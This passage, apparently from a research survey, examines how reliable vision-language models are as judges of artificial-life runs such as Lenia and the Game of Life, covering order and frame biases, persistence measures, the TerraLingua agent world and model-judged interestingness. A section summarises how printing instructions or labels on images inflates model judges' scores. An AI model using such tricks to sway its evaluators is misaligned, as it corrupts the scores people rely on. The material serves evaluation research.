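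The best-tested remedy is to have the judge describe what it sees before showing it any suggestive text. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired 499 pictures of strange scenes with false sentences that described something more ordinary. When GPT-5.1 saw the picture and sentence together, it answered only 7.9% of the questions correctly, even though the prompt told it to trust the picture. Accuracy rose to 84.2% when one call described the picture without the sentence and a second call weighed that description against the sentence.

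Most of this gain came from splitting the task in two, and hiding the sentence added the rest. Accuracy was already 63.7% when both calls included the sentence. But Kimi-K2.5 did better when the first call included the sentence, and one version of Qwen3 did best with everything in a single call, so a researcher would need to test the two-step method on the judge they plan to use. If the second call compares descriptions of two runs, they should also keep the descriptions similar in detail, because *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that judges can favour the more informative text over the one that fits the picture.

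Judges may also ignore the criterion they are given. When Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. This suggests that a judge asked for the more lifelike run might pick the better-looking one. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the correct answer was always the method that the original paper promoted, which may well have looked better overall. A clearer test would use pairs on which the criteria disagree, such as a beautiful Lenia blob that never moves and a plain one that does.

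### Order of presentation

Vu and colleagues also showed six judges the same options in different orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable, picked the same picture in every order on 65% of the questions. The least stable judge did so on 20%, not far above the 14% expected from random guessing. Each judge's average accuracy changed by less than four percentage points. A judge's overall score can therefore stay steady while many of its verdicts change with the order of the options, which matters for a search because it acts on individual verdicts.

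The strongest models of spring 2026 also have this problem. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about sets of images, using six orderings for each question. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 24% of the questions.

The usual remedy for position bias is to present each pair of runs in both orders and accept a winner only if the same run wins both times. A judge that always picks the first run will then produce only ties. A judge that picks at random will still choose the same run twice on about half the pairs, so the rule doesn't remove guessing.

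Counting the flips is also better than comparing accuracy in the two orders, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the accuracy figures. *Lost in Translation* (2026) defines position bias by comparing accuracy. Where the judge's probabilities are available, averaging them over all the orders can help. In VisionQ, this raised one small judge's accuracy from 47.0% to 56.7% but required nearly three times as many calls.

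### Choice of frames

A pattern of period 4 cycles through states A, B, C and D. The states shown to a judge depend on the number of steps between frames.

| Steps between frames | Frames shown | Apparent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D A | The true cycle |
| 2 | A C A C A | A flicker between two pictures |
| 3 | A D C B A | The cycle running backwards |
| 4 | A A A A A | Frozen |
| 5 | A B C D A | The true cycle, but five times slower |

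An oscillating pattern looks frozen when the interval between frames is a multiple of its period. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 256-step run are 32 steps apart, so they hide any oscillation with a period of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Life's blinker, a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, would appear not to change. If a Lenia creature pulses every 33 steps, its fast pulse looks like a slow drift, because the eight frames show only about a fifth of one pulse, in reverse.

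In Life, one extra frame can fix this. The rule always turns the same grid into the same next grid, so a pattern has permanently stopped changing if and only if two consecutive grids are identical. A program can make this comparison exactly. Short bursts of consecutive frames from several points in the run would show a visual judge both fast and slow changes.

Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models*, measured the effect of frame choice while building a judge called UNIVERSE. A world model here is a neural network that predicts the next frame of an environment from earlier frames and actions. UNIVERSE answers questions about which character appears and what it does in 14-frame clips of simulated gameplay from the video game *Bleeding Edge*.

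Existing models did badly at this, scoring at best 29.7% on actions and 17.2% on characters. The researchers therefore trained PaliGemma 2, a small open vision-language model, on 32,453 clips of real gameplay. Each clip came with six questions in yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open formats, with correct answers taken from game records. They changed only the component that passes visual information to the language model, which is about 0.07% of the whole model.

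The judge learned characters easily, identifying over 97% correctly after about 4,000 examples. Actions required more frames, and the frames had to span the clip. The table shows accuracy on actions when the judge saw only two frames.

| Question format | First two frames | Two frames spread across the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 84.4% | 90.5% |
| Multiple choice | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| Open answer | 65.4% | 82.7% |

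Better frames added about 6 percentage points in the yes-or-no format and about 18 in the other two. Testing only yes-or-no questions would have revealed much less of the problem. The final version of UNIVERSE uses eight frames spread evenly across the 14.

Hendriksen and colleagues then used UNIVERSE on clips from a world model. Human graders scored its answers at 75% on actions and 90% on characters in the game environment it had trained on. In six other environments, its score on actions ranged from 66% to 83%. The researchers also report substantial chance-corrected agreement among the graders, which does not measure UNIVERSE's agreement with people. The graders assessed answers that UNIVERSE had already given, which may have influenced them.

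The same approach could work in artificial life, because a simulator can supply correct answers to questions such as whether a blob moved left or split, though not to whether something is alive. Picture size would also matter, because UNIVERSE resizes every frame to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into 256 squares. On a 64 × 64 Life grid, each square would cover 4 × 4 cells, enough to contain a glider. On a 256 × 256 grid, each cell would get less than one pixel, so a glider could blur.

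Good frames are also of limited use if the judge ignores their order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of one open video model kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports similarly small losses and concludes that the models treat a video as a "bag of frames". That conclusion may be too strong, since many questions about a video don't depend on the order of its frames.

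Results from tests that do depend on order are more worrying. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) includes videos played in reverse. For six of the models tested, 59% to 75% of the wrong answers on these videos would have been right for the forward version, against a baseline of about 37%. In Sethuraman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of visual oddities, such as an inserted object, but only 31% of oddities in time, such as shuffled frames. People detected 97% of the oddities in time.

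Researchers can check a model's verdict on a simulation by shuffling or reversing the frames and asking the same question again. If the verdict is that a Lenia colony is growing, it should change to shrinking when the frames run backwards. If the verdict stays the same, the model is probably relying on what colonies usually do.

### Rendering, colour and visible labels

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight judges how well 500 generated pictures matched their instructions. They then altered the pictures in ways that didn't improve the match, such as changing the brightness or contrast, adding black borders, drawing boxes around objects, or printing text on the picture. Every judge was vulnerable to some of these changes. Printing the instruction itself on the picture raised scores most consistently, and even printing the words "Reference Image" could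 raise them. Warnings in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and asking judges to choose between two pictures didn't solve it either.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) changed only how a program rendered fixed three-dimensional scenes. Moving the camera from overhead to eye level changed CLIP scores by 21% to 39%, and brighter lighting tended to go with larger shifts. Some of this may be legitimate, because a new angle or better light can also change what a person can see. Similarly, a Lenia palette that shows very low values as black hides a faint trail from both people and models.

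As with novelty scores, rendering the same run in grey or another palette shows whether the verdict depends on colour. When comparing two runs, the researcher should use the same palette, brightness and borders for both. The researcher should also remove labels, including species names, generation counters, scores and informative file names, before the judge sees the run. A counter showing "generation 5,000", for example, suggests success regardless of what is in the picture.

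Researchers can also test a judge with mirror images of runs in Life and standard Lenia. The rules of both systems treat left and right alike, so the mirror image of a run is an equally valid run with the same behaviour. If a judge labels a creature alive but its mirror image lifeless, researchers can tell that it has made an error without having to define life.

### Repeated calls, new versions and related models

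The same request can produce different answers, even at temperature 0. Paruchuri and colleagues sent two Gemini models identical questions about sets of medical images six times. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer at least once on 3% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash on 10%. When they reordered the images, these figures rose to 10% and 14%. Most of Flash's apparent sensitivity to order may therefore have been variation between calls. A study of order effects needs repeated calls in a fixed order as a baseline.

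A judge's overall test score can also change from one run to the next. One judge in VisionQ scored 48.5% in the main test and 53.7% in a new run on the same 309 questions. If a judge can vary that much between runs, a five-point difference between two simulation methods would mean little.

Researchers deal with this by asking the model more than once. Pham used ten trials for each combination of task, judge and method. UNIVERSE took the majority of five answers, but its settings always selected the most probable word. The five answers should therefore have been nearly identical, and the vote probably added little. Paruchuri and colleagues found that asking twice and setting aside the questions where the answers disagreed raised accuracy on the rest from 62.9% to 64.8%. A majority of three calls gave the same accuracy without setting anything aside, and six calls did slightly worse. So repetition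 is more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for correcting them.

A change of model version is harder to detect because companies can update a model without changing its name, as Paruchuri and colleagues note. A newer version may also be worse in some respects. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from visual questions and found that some newer models were more likely than their predecessors to describe a picture that wasn't there. Researchers can protect themselves by saving every reply with its date and regularly resubmitting a fixed set of reference runs. They can also use an open model and keep their own copy.

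Judges may also favour the output of their own model family. This can matter when a model designs the rules, writes the target prompts or controls the inhabitants, but not in an ordinary Lenia run, which no language model wrote. The size of the effect is uncertain. Roytburg and colleagues reported in January 2026 that about half of earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance after they controlled for how well the judge could handle hard questions.

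In Lai and Huang's tests, the misleading sentences written by a Gemini model were probably just more persuasive than those written by GPT-4o, which can look like favouritism when the judge is also a Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 answered 67% of questions correctly with the Gemini sentences and 89%, on a smaller set, with the GPT-4o sentences. GPT-5.1, from a different family, also did far worse with the Gemini sentences, at 8% against 68%. A fair test of favouritism needs judges and writers from at least two families, in every combination. Hiding the writer's name is sensible but may not be enough, because style can reveal it.

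### Control runs and stable mistakes

A judge can produce a verdict without using the run. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models confidently described pictures they had not been given more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions typical of formal tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. In Sethuraman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 9% of the time that a ten-second black video contained no answer, while people always did.

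Control runs can show whether a model's "yes" depends on what happens in the simulation. The researcher mixes blank, noisy and shuffled runs with the real ones and sends the same request with each. Asadi and colleagues found that models behave differently when told that the picture is missing, so the request shouldn't reveal which runs are controls. Blank runs show how often the wording alone produces a "yes". Noisy runs show whether texture without structure is enough, and shuffled runs show whether the judge uses the order of events. If a judge finds life in 90 of 100 Lenia runs but also in 70 of 100 runs of static, its "yes" is weak evidence of life in Lenia.

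A judge that passes a blank control may still be answering the wrong question. In VisionQ, all six judges fell to roughly chance when the pictures were blank, so they were using the pictures. Yet they did almost as well without the named criterion as with it.

Repeating the call doesn't solve this either, because it removes only errors that vary between calls. Suppose a lifeless run has a glossy texture that leads a judge to call it "alive" 60% of the time. The majority of five independent calls is then wrong about 68% of the time, and with enough calls the error becomes almost certain. A judge that said "alive" about every run would give perfectly repeatable verdicts without distinguishing living runs from lifeless ones.

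*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) tests repeatability and sensitivity separately, because a model can be "deterministic yet perceptually inert". To test sensitivity, it steadily degrades drone images and checks whether the judge's scores fall as the images get worse. A Lenia version of this test could gradually erase a creature or replace more and more of it with noise. If the score stayed the same until the creature was gone, the judge was not scoring the creature.

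Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence than agreement between repeated calls to one model, but different models can make the same mistake. On ten VisionQ questions, none of the 21 judges picked the answer marked as correct, and typically 17 of them agreed on another picture. Human raters had seen six of these questions, and on four of the six at least one rater agreed with the models. Some of the marked answers may therefore be wrong, but asking another model wouldn't settle which ones.

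## Judging whether something persists

Agreement between judges can't show which verdict is right, but the simulation's own program can answer some questions, often including whether something lasted. However, "lasted" has at least four meanings. A structure may stay exactly as it was. A form may survive while its material changes, as a wave does. A population may outlive all its original members. Or activity may continue, whatever is producing it. A judge asked "Does anything persist?" has to guess which meaning the researcher intends.

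### Five cases

| Case | Unchanged structure | Form kept, material changed | Population outlives its members | Activity continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still life, such as a 2 × 2 block | Yes | No, since nothing changes | No, since nothing dies | No |
| Glider | No | Yes, every four steps | No, since there is only one | Yes, in a cycle |
| Oscillator, such as the blinker | Only at every second step | Partly, since one cell stays live | No, since there is only one | Yes, in a cycle |
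| Lenia creature that splits | No | Yes, until the split | Yes, if its descendants outlive it | Yes, while any of them moves |
| World whose first population is replaced | No | Not for any individual | Yes, if the newcomers count as the same population | Yes |

The glider is the clearest case of a pattern that persists after its original cells have died. Of the five cells live at the start, only one is live four steps later, and none is live after eight. The blinker replaces two of its three live cells at every step and returns to its original cells every second step.

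The last two rows depend on how "the same creature" and "the same population" are defined. A program can record that a blob became two blobs, or that a population's founders are all dead, but it can't determine from this alone whether the creature or the population still exists.

### What a program can count

The simplest measure is mass, meaning the number of live cells in Life or the sum of all cell values in Lenia. Mass shows whether anything is left, so checking it would have caught the ASAL++ runs in which the patterns vanished. But mass doesn't distinguish moving patterns from fixed ones. In Life, a glider always has five live cells, and so does the boat, which is a still life. In Lenia, mass can also stay level while one creature fades and another grows elsewhere.

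Measuring activity, for example by counting the cells that change per step, distinguishes the boat from the glider but not the glider from the blinker, because in both the glider and the blinker exactly two cells die and two come alive at every step. ASAL's plateau signal also measures activity, but as change in CLIP embeddings.

A program that tracks shapes tells all three apart. It finds each connected group of live cells and checks whether the same outline appears later, perhaps in a different place. Four steps are enough to prove that a glider alone on an endless grid will persist forever. Life's rule is the same everywhere and involves no chance, so a grid that matches an earlier one apart from a shift will repeat that shift forever.

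Lenia rarely allows such a proof. A creature's values may never repeat exactly, so the researcher has to decide how much its shape can change and still count as the same, and how bright a cell must be to belong to the creature. If a faint bridge with a value of 0.1 joins two bright blobs, the program finds one creature with a cut-off of 0.05 but two with a cut-off of 0.2.

Time to extinction is the usual measure of how long a population persists. It is exact once someone has decided which group's extinction matters. If the founding family dies out at step 500 and a rival family continues to step 3,000, the founding family lasted 500 steps and the population lasted 3,000.

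### Whether it is the same individual

Even descriptions of the glider are unclear about identity. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes gliders as moving across the grid and also as replicating their structure. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) states that after four steps the glider "reproduces itself in form, but shifted in space". For an animal, moving and reproducing are different events, because only reproducing creates a new individual. A glider's cells are the same under either description, so counting them cannot show whether it has moved or reproduced.

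The choice matters more when a creature splits. Suppose a Lenia creature splits at step 400, and one daughter fades at step 600 and the other at step 1,000. The original creature lived for 400 steps if splitting ended it, or for 600 or 1,000 if it continued as one of the daughters. A tracking program needs a rule to decide this, such as giving the parent's label to the larger daughter. The rule makes the count repeatable, but the researcher still has to choose it.

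Some researchers have tried to replace this choice with a measurement. David Krakauer and colleagues, in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), treat an individual as something that carries information forward in time. They divide a world into a candidate system S and its environment E, and ask how well the present predicts the system's next state:

I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ, Eₙ) = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ)

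Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable gives about another. The term I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ) is the information the system's current state gives about its next state, and I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Eₙ | Sₙ) is the information the environment adds. When the environment adds nothing, the system is "informationally closed".

Suppose we run Life many times, and a patch of the grid contains a block in half of them and is empty in the rest, with nothing nearby. The patch's present state then gives one bit of information about its next state, and the environment adds none. In a single run, the same block scores zero because there is no uncertainty to remove. The measure therefore requires a set of runs rather than one video. A person or a search program must also propose which cells make up the candidate, and for a glider that set of cells has to move.

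*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes another measure, in which Randall Beer considers every possible state of the cells that border a glider and picks out those in which the glider is still alive at the next step. This measures robustness, which a video of an undisturbed glider can't show. But Beer first needed a definition of a living glider.

The most detailed proposal, *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026), starts from the problem of exact copies. Two identical gliders on a grid have the same shape, but they can be distinguished because disturbing one changes its own future and doesn't affect the other's unless they meet.

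The definition has two parts. One is continuity. Doubrovinski follows a region of cells from one step to the next and gives each step a cost:

cost = max{ K(new | old), K(old | new) }

K(new | old) is a Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the new contents when given the old contents, the rule and the times. A step has a low score if little information appears or disappears. A history's score is the highest score among its steps, and the distance between an early region and a late one is the lowest score of any history connecting them. The distance can therefore stay small under gradual replacement, where each step changes only a few bits but nothing of the original contents may remain after enough steps.

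Continuity alone doesn't show that a pattern persists, as Doubrovinski proves. A short program can write out a simple pattern such as a glider from scratch, so a history that changes little information at each step can still lead from the glider to a patch of empty grid. A complicated pattern takes more steps to erase. If it contains 100 random bits and each step may change about 5, reaching empty space takes roughly 20 steps.

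The other part of the definition is therefore an experiment. The researcher replaces the contents of the early region, reruns the world, and looks at the later region. The early region "transmits" to the later one if, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, the replacement can be identified from the later region's contents to within a few bits. A short program must also be able to locate the later region, so the researcher can't simply pick whichever cells happen to hold the information. The two regions are "separated" if at least three quarters of the replacements leave almost no trace in the later region.

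A program can't compute K exactly, but it can approximate the experiment by counting outcomes. A 4 × 4 patch of Life has 65,536 possible contents, few enough for the program to try them all. If they lead to 65,536 different states in the later region, the patch has passed on all 16 of its bits. If they lead to 256 equally common states, it has passed on 8 bits, and if they all lead to the same state, it has passed on none.

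Doubrovinski applies the definition to the parity rule, under which a cell's next state depends on whether an odd or even number of its neighbours is live. A square region with sides of q cells splits into four separated individuals by step q. The threshold doesn't need to be finely chosen, because the split holds over a range of thresholds that grows with q². This improves on a tracking program's arbitrary label, but the parity rule is a favourable example because it doesn't damp disturbances. In Life, many different patches die out and leave the same empty grid, so it is impossible to tell from the later grid which patch was there. The definition may be much harder to apply in Life.

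Doubrovinski shows that two systems can produce identical runs and still contain different individuals. For example, a screen replaying a recording of a glider displays the same pictures as Life, but changing one frame of the recording has no effect on the next. On this definition, no judge can establish identity from a video alone. It would need to see how the pattern responds to a disturbance.

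No published study appears to have asked a model directly whether something persists and compared its answers with a program's. This would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take Game of Life runs with known answers, ask separately about structure, form, population and activity, and include consecutive frames so that an oscillator doesn't look frozen. The researcher could then add cases with splits and replacements, stating the tracking rule in the question. Without a rule, the answer to "Is it the same creature?" would mostly reflect the model's own convention.

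### A world in which survival was counted

The closest work to such a study used a program to measure survival and a model to interpret what the survivors did. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) introduced TerraLingua, a simulated world of language-model agents. The IT services company's AI lab built it to study how groups of agents develop shared habits and institutions.

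TerraLingua is a grid of 50 × 50 cells with food on some of them. A run starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy. An agent loses one unit per step, gains energy by eating, and dies when it runs out of energy or reaches 100 steps of age. It can move, send messages to nearby agents, give energy away or steal it, and use 50 units of energy to produce an offspring. It can also write an "artifact", a text note that stays in the world and may outlast its writer. An open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, chooses every agent's actions.

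The researchers tested eight conditions with five random seeds each. A run ended at extinction or after 3,000 steps, so no judge had to decide whether the population had survived. The table gives averages for the six conditions whose lifetimes the researchers report as numbers. The last column gives the length of the longest chain of artifacts in which each builds on an earlier one.

| Condition | Population lifetime, in steps | Artifacts per agent | Longest chain of artifacts |
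|---|---|---|---|
| Main condition | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Agents can't see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No encouragement to explore or choose goals | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Memory of 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Plentiful food and a 20-step memory | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |
| Agents urged to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | Not stated |

In the main condition, it would take at least 17 consecutive lifetimes to span an average run, so the population clearly outlived its members. Populations of agents urged to be creative barely did so, lasting 108 steps on average when one agent can live for 100. These agents wrote many notes but seldom looked for food or reproduced.

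The advantage of worlds with invisible artifacts is less certain. A single run ending at step 100 instead of step 3,000 would lower a five-run average by 580 steps, the whole difference between 2,251 and 1,671. Runs were also limited to 3,000 steps, so we don't know how long the most durable populations would have lasted. The difference between 108 and 1,671 is much more certain, because five creative runs could not average 108 steps if any of them had lasted beyond step 539.

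### Why the longest-lived world may not be the most interesting

A block in the Game of Life lasts forever if nothing hits it, but it is dull to watch. TerraLingua reports a less extreme version of this problem. The longest-lived populations were those whose agents couldn't read one another's notes, but they also had the shortest chains of artifacts in the table. Agents could write, but later agents couldn't build on what earlier ones had written.

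The researchers suggest that these agents survived longer because they had less to think about. Another possible reason is that they couldn't read notes, so they couldn't pick up false beliefs from them. Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a run in which one note advised caution about unknown dangers. Agents copied the note and strengthened its warning until, by step 35, it said that all food areas were fatal. There was no danger, but the agents stopped collecting food and the population starved.

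In another run, two factions fought over territory through manifestos and overwrote a single marker 31 times. The agents rarely fed or reproduced for about 70 steps, and this run also ended in starvation. A survival count would rank both of these eventful worlds near the bottom. Cognizant also reports a cooperative system that lasted more than 35 generations, so eventful worlds don't always end early. The company selected these examples from many runs, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

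An automated measure of the texts' complexity also ranks the conditions differently from the survival count. The researchers scored each text by how poorly it compressed, how rare its words were, how poorly a small language model predicted it, and how deeply its sentences nested, though complicated writing isn't necessarily interesting. The creative condition had the shortest-lived worlds but the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the condition with invisible artifacts.

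Survival still matters, because a tradition can't develop in a population that dies after one generation. The researchers conclude that a long-lived population is necessary for cumulative culture but not sufficient. The evidence fits this, but it's unclear how long a population has to last. Agents with a longer memory produced the longest chains, averaging 200 artifacts, in less than half the time that populations in the main condition lasted.

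### The AI Anthropologist

The chains of artifacts are inferences made by the "AI Anthropologist", a pair of Anthropic models that read the logs after a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels behaviour and rates novelty, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sorts artifacts by their role and infers which earlier ones each writer drew on. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. The agents don't know how the Anthropologist assesses them, and its judgements never reach the simulation, so they can't adapt their behaviour to suit its judgements.

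To label an agent's life, Sonnet chooses from a fixed list of events, such as a birth or a claim to territory, and longer behaviours, such as foraging or altruism. For each label, it must give an exact supporting quotation from the log and a confidence score from 0 to 10. It also notes wider patterns, such as specialisation. A second call then receives the log and the labels, and accepts, rejects or corrects each label.

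This audit helps catch invented evidence, because quotations can be checked against the log. It is less effective at catching omissions. The auditor's instructions are to verify the existing labels, not to start again, so an event that the first call missed will usually stay missing. The auditor is also the same model that assigned the labels. If Sonnet too readily labels a gift of energy as altruism, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the label.

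Sonnet compares each new artifact with all earlier ones in the run and scores its novelty from 0 to 5. The researchers average five of these scores, which reduces random variation but not a bias the scores share. The score also depends on when the artifact appears. "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with. Later artifacts in a long run have more predecessors to differ from, so a falling novelty score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have become less inventive.

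The Anthropologist's group labels depend on an earlier decision about which agents belong together. Before Sonnet reads a group's log, a program adds up the contacts between agents over the whole run and divides the agents into communities. A parent-child link adds 10 points to a connection, a message 0.5 and a sighting 0.1, so relatives are likely to end up in the same community, even when some died before others were born. This is a reasonable way to define a community that outlives its members, but the community's persistence is partly a result of the weights the researchers chose.

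Traditions raise the same problem as the splitting Lenia creature. Cognizant's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes a later, public version of the world, in which the company planted a joke scripture with six rules for ranking well with language models. Agents expanded it to more than 2,550 practices, and a rival group then destroyed 98.6% of the text. One surviving passage tells readers to be truthful, show their work and respect consent. A program can count copies, edits and readers, but deciding whether this passage is still the original scripture requires judgement, even if a chain of small edits connects the two.

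Population survival is also hard to interpret in the public world, because visitors can keep adding agents to a population that would not sustain itself. The length of a family line is a better measure there than the age of the whole population, and Cognizant reports a line of 117 generations.

We don't know how often people would agree with the Anthropologist. The researchers write that they evaluated it by comparing its analyses with human assessments, but their results and appendices don't report the number of raters, the sample of logs or an agreement figure. Cognizant's three posts don't include a comparison either. The labels may well be good, since Sonnet had detailed instructions and had to quote its evidence, but these safeguards don't measure its accuracy.

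The researchers could partly check the Anthropologist's labels against the simulator's logs, without human raters. The logs record every birth, theft and gift of energy, so a program could calculate what share of these events the Anthropologist found and what share it labelled wrongly. The researchers would still need people to check labels such as "deception" and "altruism", which depend on an agent's reasons as well as its actions.

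## Judging whether a run is interesting

A simulator's log can show whether a population survived, but not whether the run was interesting, because that depends on who is watching and what they have already seen. When researchers ask a model which of two runs is more interesting, they rely on it having learned what people find interesting. Most of the evidence on whether models have learned this comes from work outside artificial life, on training software agents, evolving images and ranking theorems.

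### How interest differs from novelty, complexity and beauty

| Example | Novelty | Complexity | Beauty | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | High pixel by pixel, since no frame repeats | As high as possible | Low | Low |
| A face bred on Picbreeder | Low, since everyone knows faces | Moderate | Varies | High for the first one, lower for the fiftieth |
| Langton's ant | Low until a sudden change after about 10,000 steps | Tiny rule, messy picture | Low | High for a viewer who knows the rule |

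Langton's ant walks on a grid of black and white cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, then flips the cell's colour and moves forward one cell. Starting on an all-white grid, it leaves an untidy blob for about 10,000 steps and then begins to build a straight diagonal road that repeats every 104 steps. The picture is plain, but the road surprises anyone who knows the rule, because neither the rule nor the first 10,000 steps suggest it. A judge that sees only the final frame, a blob with a stripe coming out of it, has no basis for judging the road surprising.

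How interesting the Picbreeder face seems also depends on what the viewer knows. It is interesting because a small network of mathematical functions produced it and nobody drew it. Someone who took it for an ordinary cartoon would probably not find it interesting.

*A Matter of Interest* (2025), which compares how people and language models judge maths problems, treats surprise and novelty as separate qualities. Its questionnaire for the models lists eleven possible reasons for finding a problem interesting. For example, the problem may have a surprising result, be unlike any seen before, be elegant, be useful in other problems or let people play around with examples. That last reason probably explains much of the Game of Life's appeal.

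In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) found that novelty explains very little about which theorems people single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked theorems. People had singled theorems out by marking them as main results, putting them on curated lists or naming them. The study's novelty score resembles ASAL's, since it measures how far a theorem's embedding is from its nearest predecessor. In pairs of one singled-out theorem and one other, the score ranked the singled-out theorem higher 57% of the time for main results, 51% for curated lists and 47% for named theorems, compared with 50% by chance. A combination of 15 features, including proof length and the depth of the chain of results beneath the theorem, got 78% to 83%, better than any single feature.

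### The argument for asking a model

The idea of using a model for this judgement comes from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). They were training software agents on a very large supply of tasks and needed a way to skip the pointless ones, such as endlessly rearranging the silverware. Formulas for novelty or diversity had often led to degenerate results. But people can recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write about what they find interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on this writing "already internalize human concepts of interestingness".

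Using a foundation model to judge whether a run is interesting assumes that people's writing is a good record of what interests them, which is only partly true. People also write about things because they are famous or easy to teach. They have written a huge amount about Conway's Life and almost nothing about most of the other 262,143 Life-like rules. People rarely describe a dull Lenia run, so a model has few examples of what to reject. Captions are even less direct evidence, because they usually describe what a picture shows, not whether it is worth looking at.

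The argument also requires people to agree enough that a model can learn a common taste. Gangloff's results support this for mathematicians. When a single set of weights for the 15 features replaced separate sets for main results, curated lists and named theorems, it kept 91% to 99% of their predictive power. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but the effect was small. However, Picbreeder's visitors lacked the long training that mathematicians share. Earle and colleagues describe one prolific user who kept breeding basic shapes and straight lines, while others preferred insects or faces. A judge with average taste might have rejected many of the images that made the site varied.

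Even if a common taste exists and the training data records it, the model still has to apply it to something unfamiliar. It might answer an easier question instead, such as which picture is most recognisable. This is the least certain part of the argument, and only experiments can settle it.

### What OMNI and OMNI-EPIC tested

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with larger numbers ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. One version of the training chose tasks at random. A second favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, a sign that it was learning. OMNI did the same but also used GPT-3, an early language model, to identify boring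 tasks, and made those a thousand times less likely to come up.

The agent learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks with OMNI, compared with 9 without GPT-3's advice and 3 with randomly chosen tasks. OMNI also did about as well as an "oracle", a version that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models capture key aspects of what people find interesting.

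The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3 may have extended the pattern in the prompt's three worked examples. In one of them, the agent could already collect wood, and the answer marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as boring and making a sword as interesting. The researchers had defined boring tasks as repeats, and the examples followed the same definition.

In a later experiment in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks without any examples, and the agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 and 0 for the other methods. But those methods used random tasks that were mostly too hard, so GPT-4 may have done better because it suggested easier tasks, whether or not they were more interesting.

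When the researchers added synonyms in the Crafter work, GPT-3 labeled "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". The agent knew no English, so the two instructions were as different to it as any other pair, though a person would have agreed with GPT-3. The agent learned 307 tasks with this judge and 393 after the researchers explained the problem in the prompt, about the same as the 389 it learned with the oracle. A prompt for judging artificial life should similarly specify the viewer, because a Lenia creature that delights a newcomer may bore a researcher who has seen a thousand of them.

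*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that models also invent the tasks and write them as code for a physics simulator. One model call proposes an interesting task. A second compares it with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it adds nothing. In one run described in detail, this check rejected only one task out of 23, so either the proposals were very good or the check was lenient.

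Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and the answers matched the system's automatic check 72.7% of the time. To measure interest, the researchers relied on a model rather than people, counting the solved tasks that the model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC beat a version with no request for interesting tasks, but this comparison is nearly circular because OMNI-EPIC had already used a model to remove tasks that seemed dull. OMNI-EPIC's tasks were also more varied, as measured by text embeddings. This is better evidence, but it comes from only three runs per method, and varied tasks are not necessarily interesting.

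### Gemini in place of Picbreeder's visitors

Earle and colleagues' replication of Picbreeder is a much closer test for artificial life, because the judge sees pictures and its results can be compared with a large human archive. Gemini 2.5 Pro made every choice that visitors used to make. It started each session by viewing 100 pictures from the shared archive, including top-rated, recent and random ones, and either picked one to continue from or started afresh. It then chose parents from 15 pictures per generation for 20 generations, and at the end published one picture with a title. Other Gemini calls, with no memory of the sessions, rated published pictures from 1 to 5.

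Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting with six random seeds. They compared the results with 9,758 pictures people published on the original site. A run of that size with full memory would cost about $10,000, or roughly five cents per breeding choice. That is cheaper than human labour, but it would add up quickly in a search as large as ASAL's.

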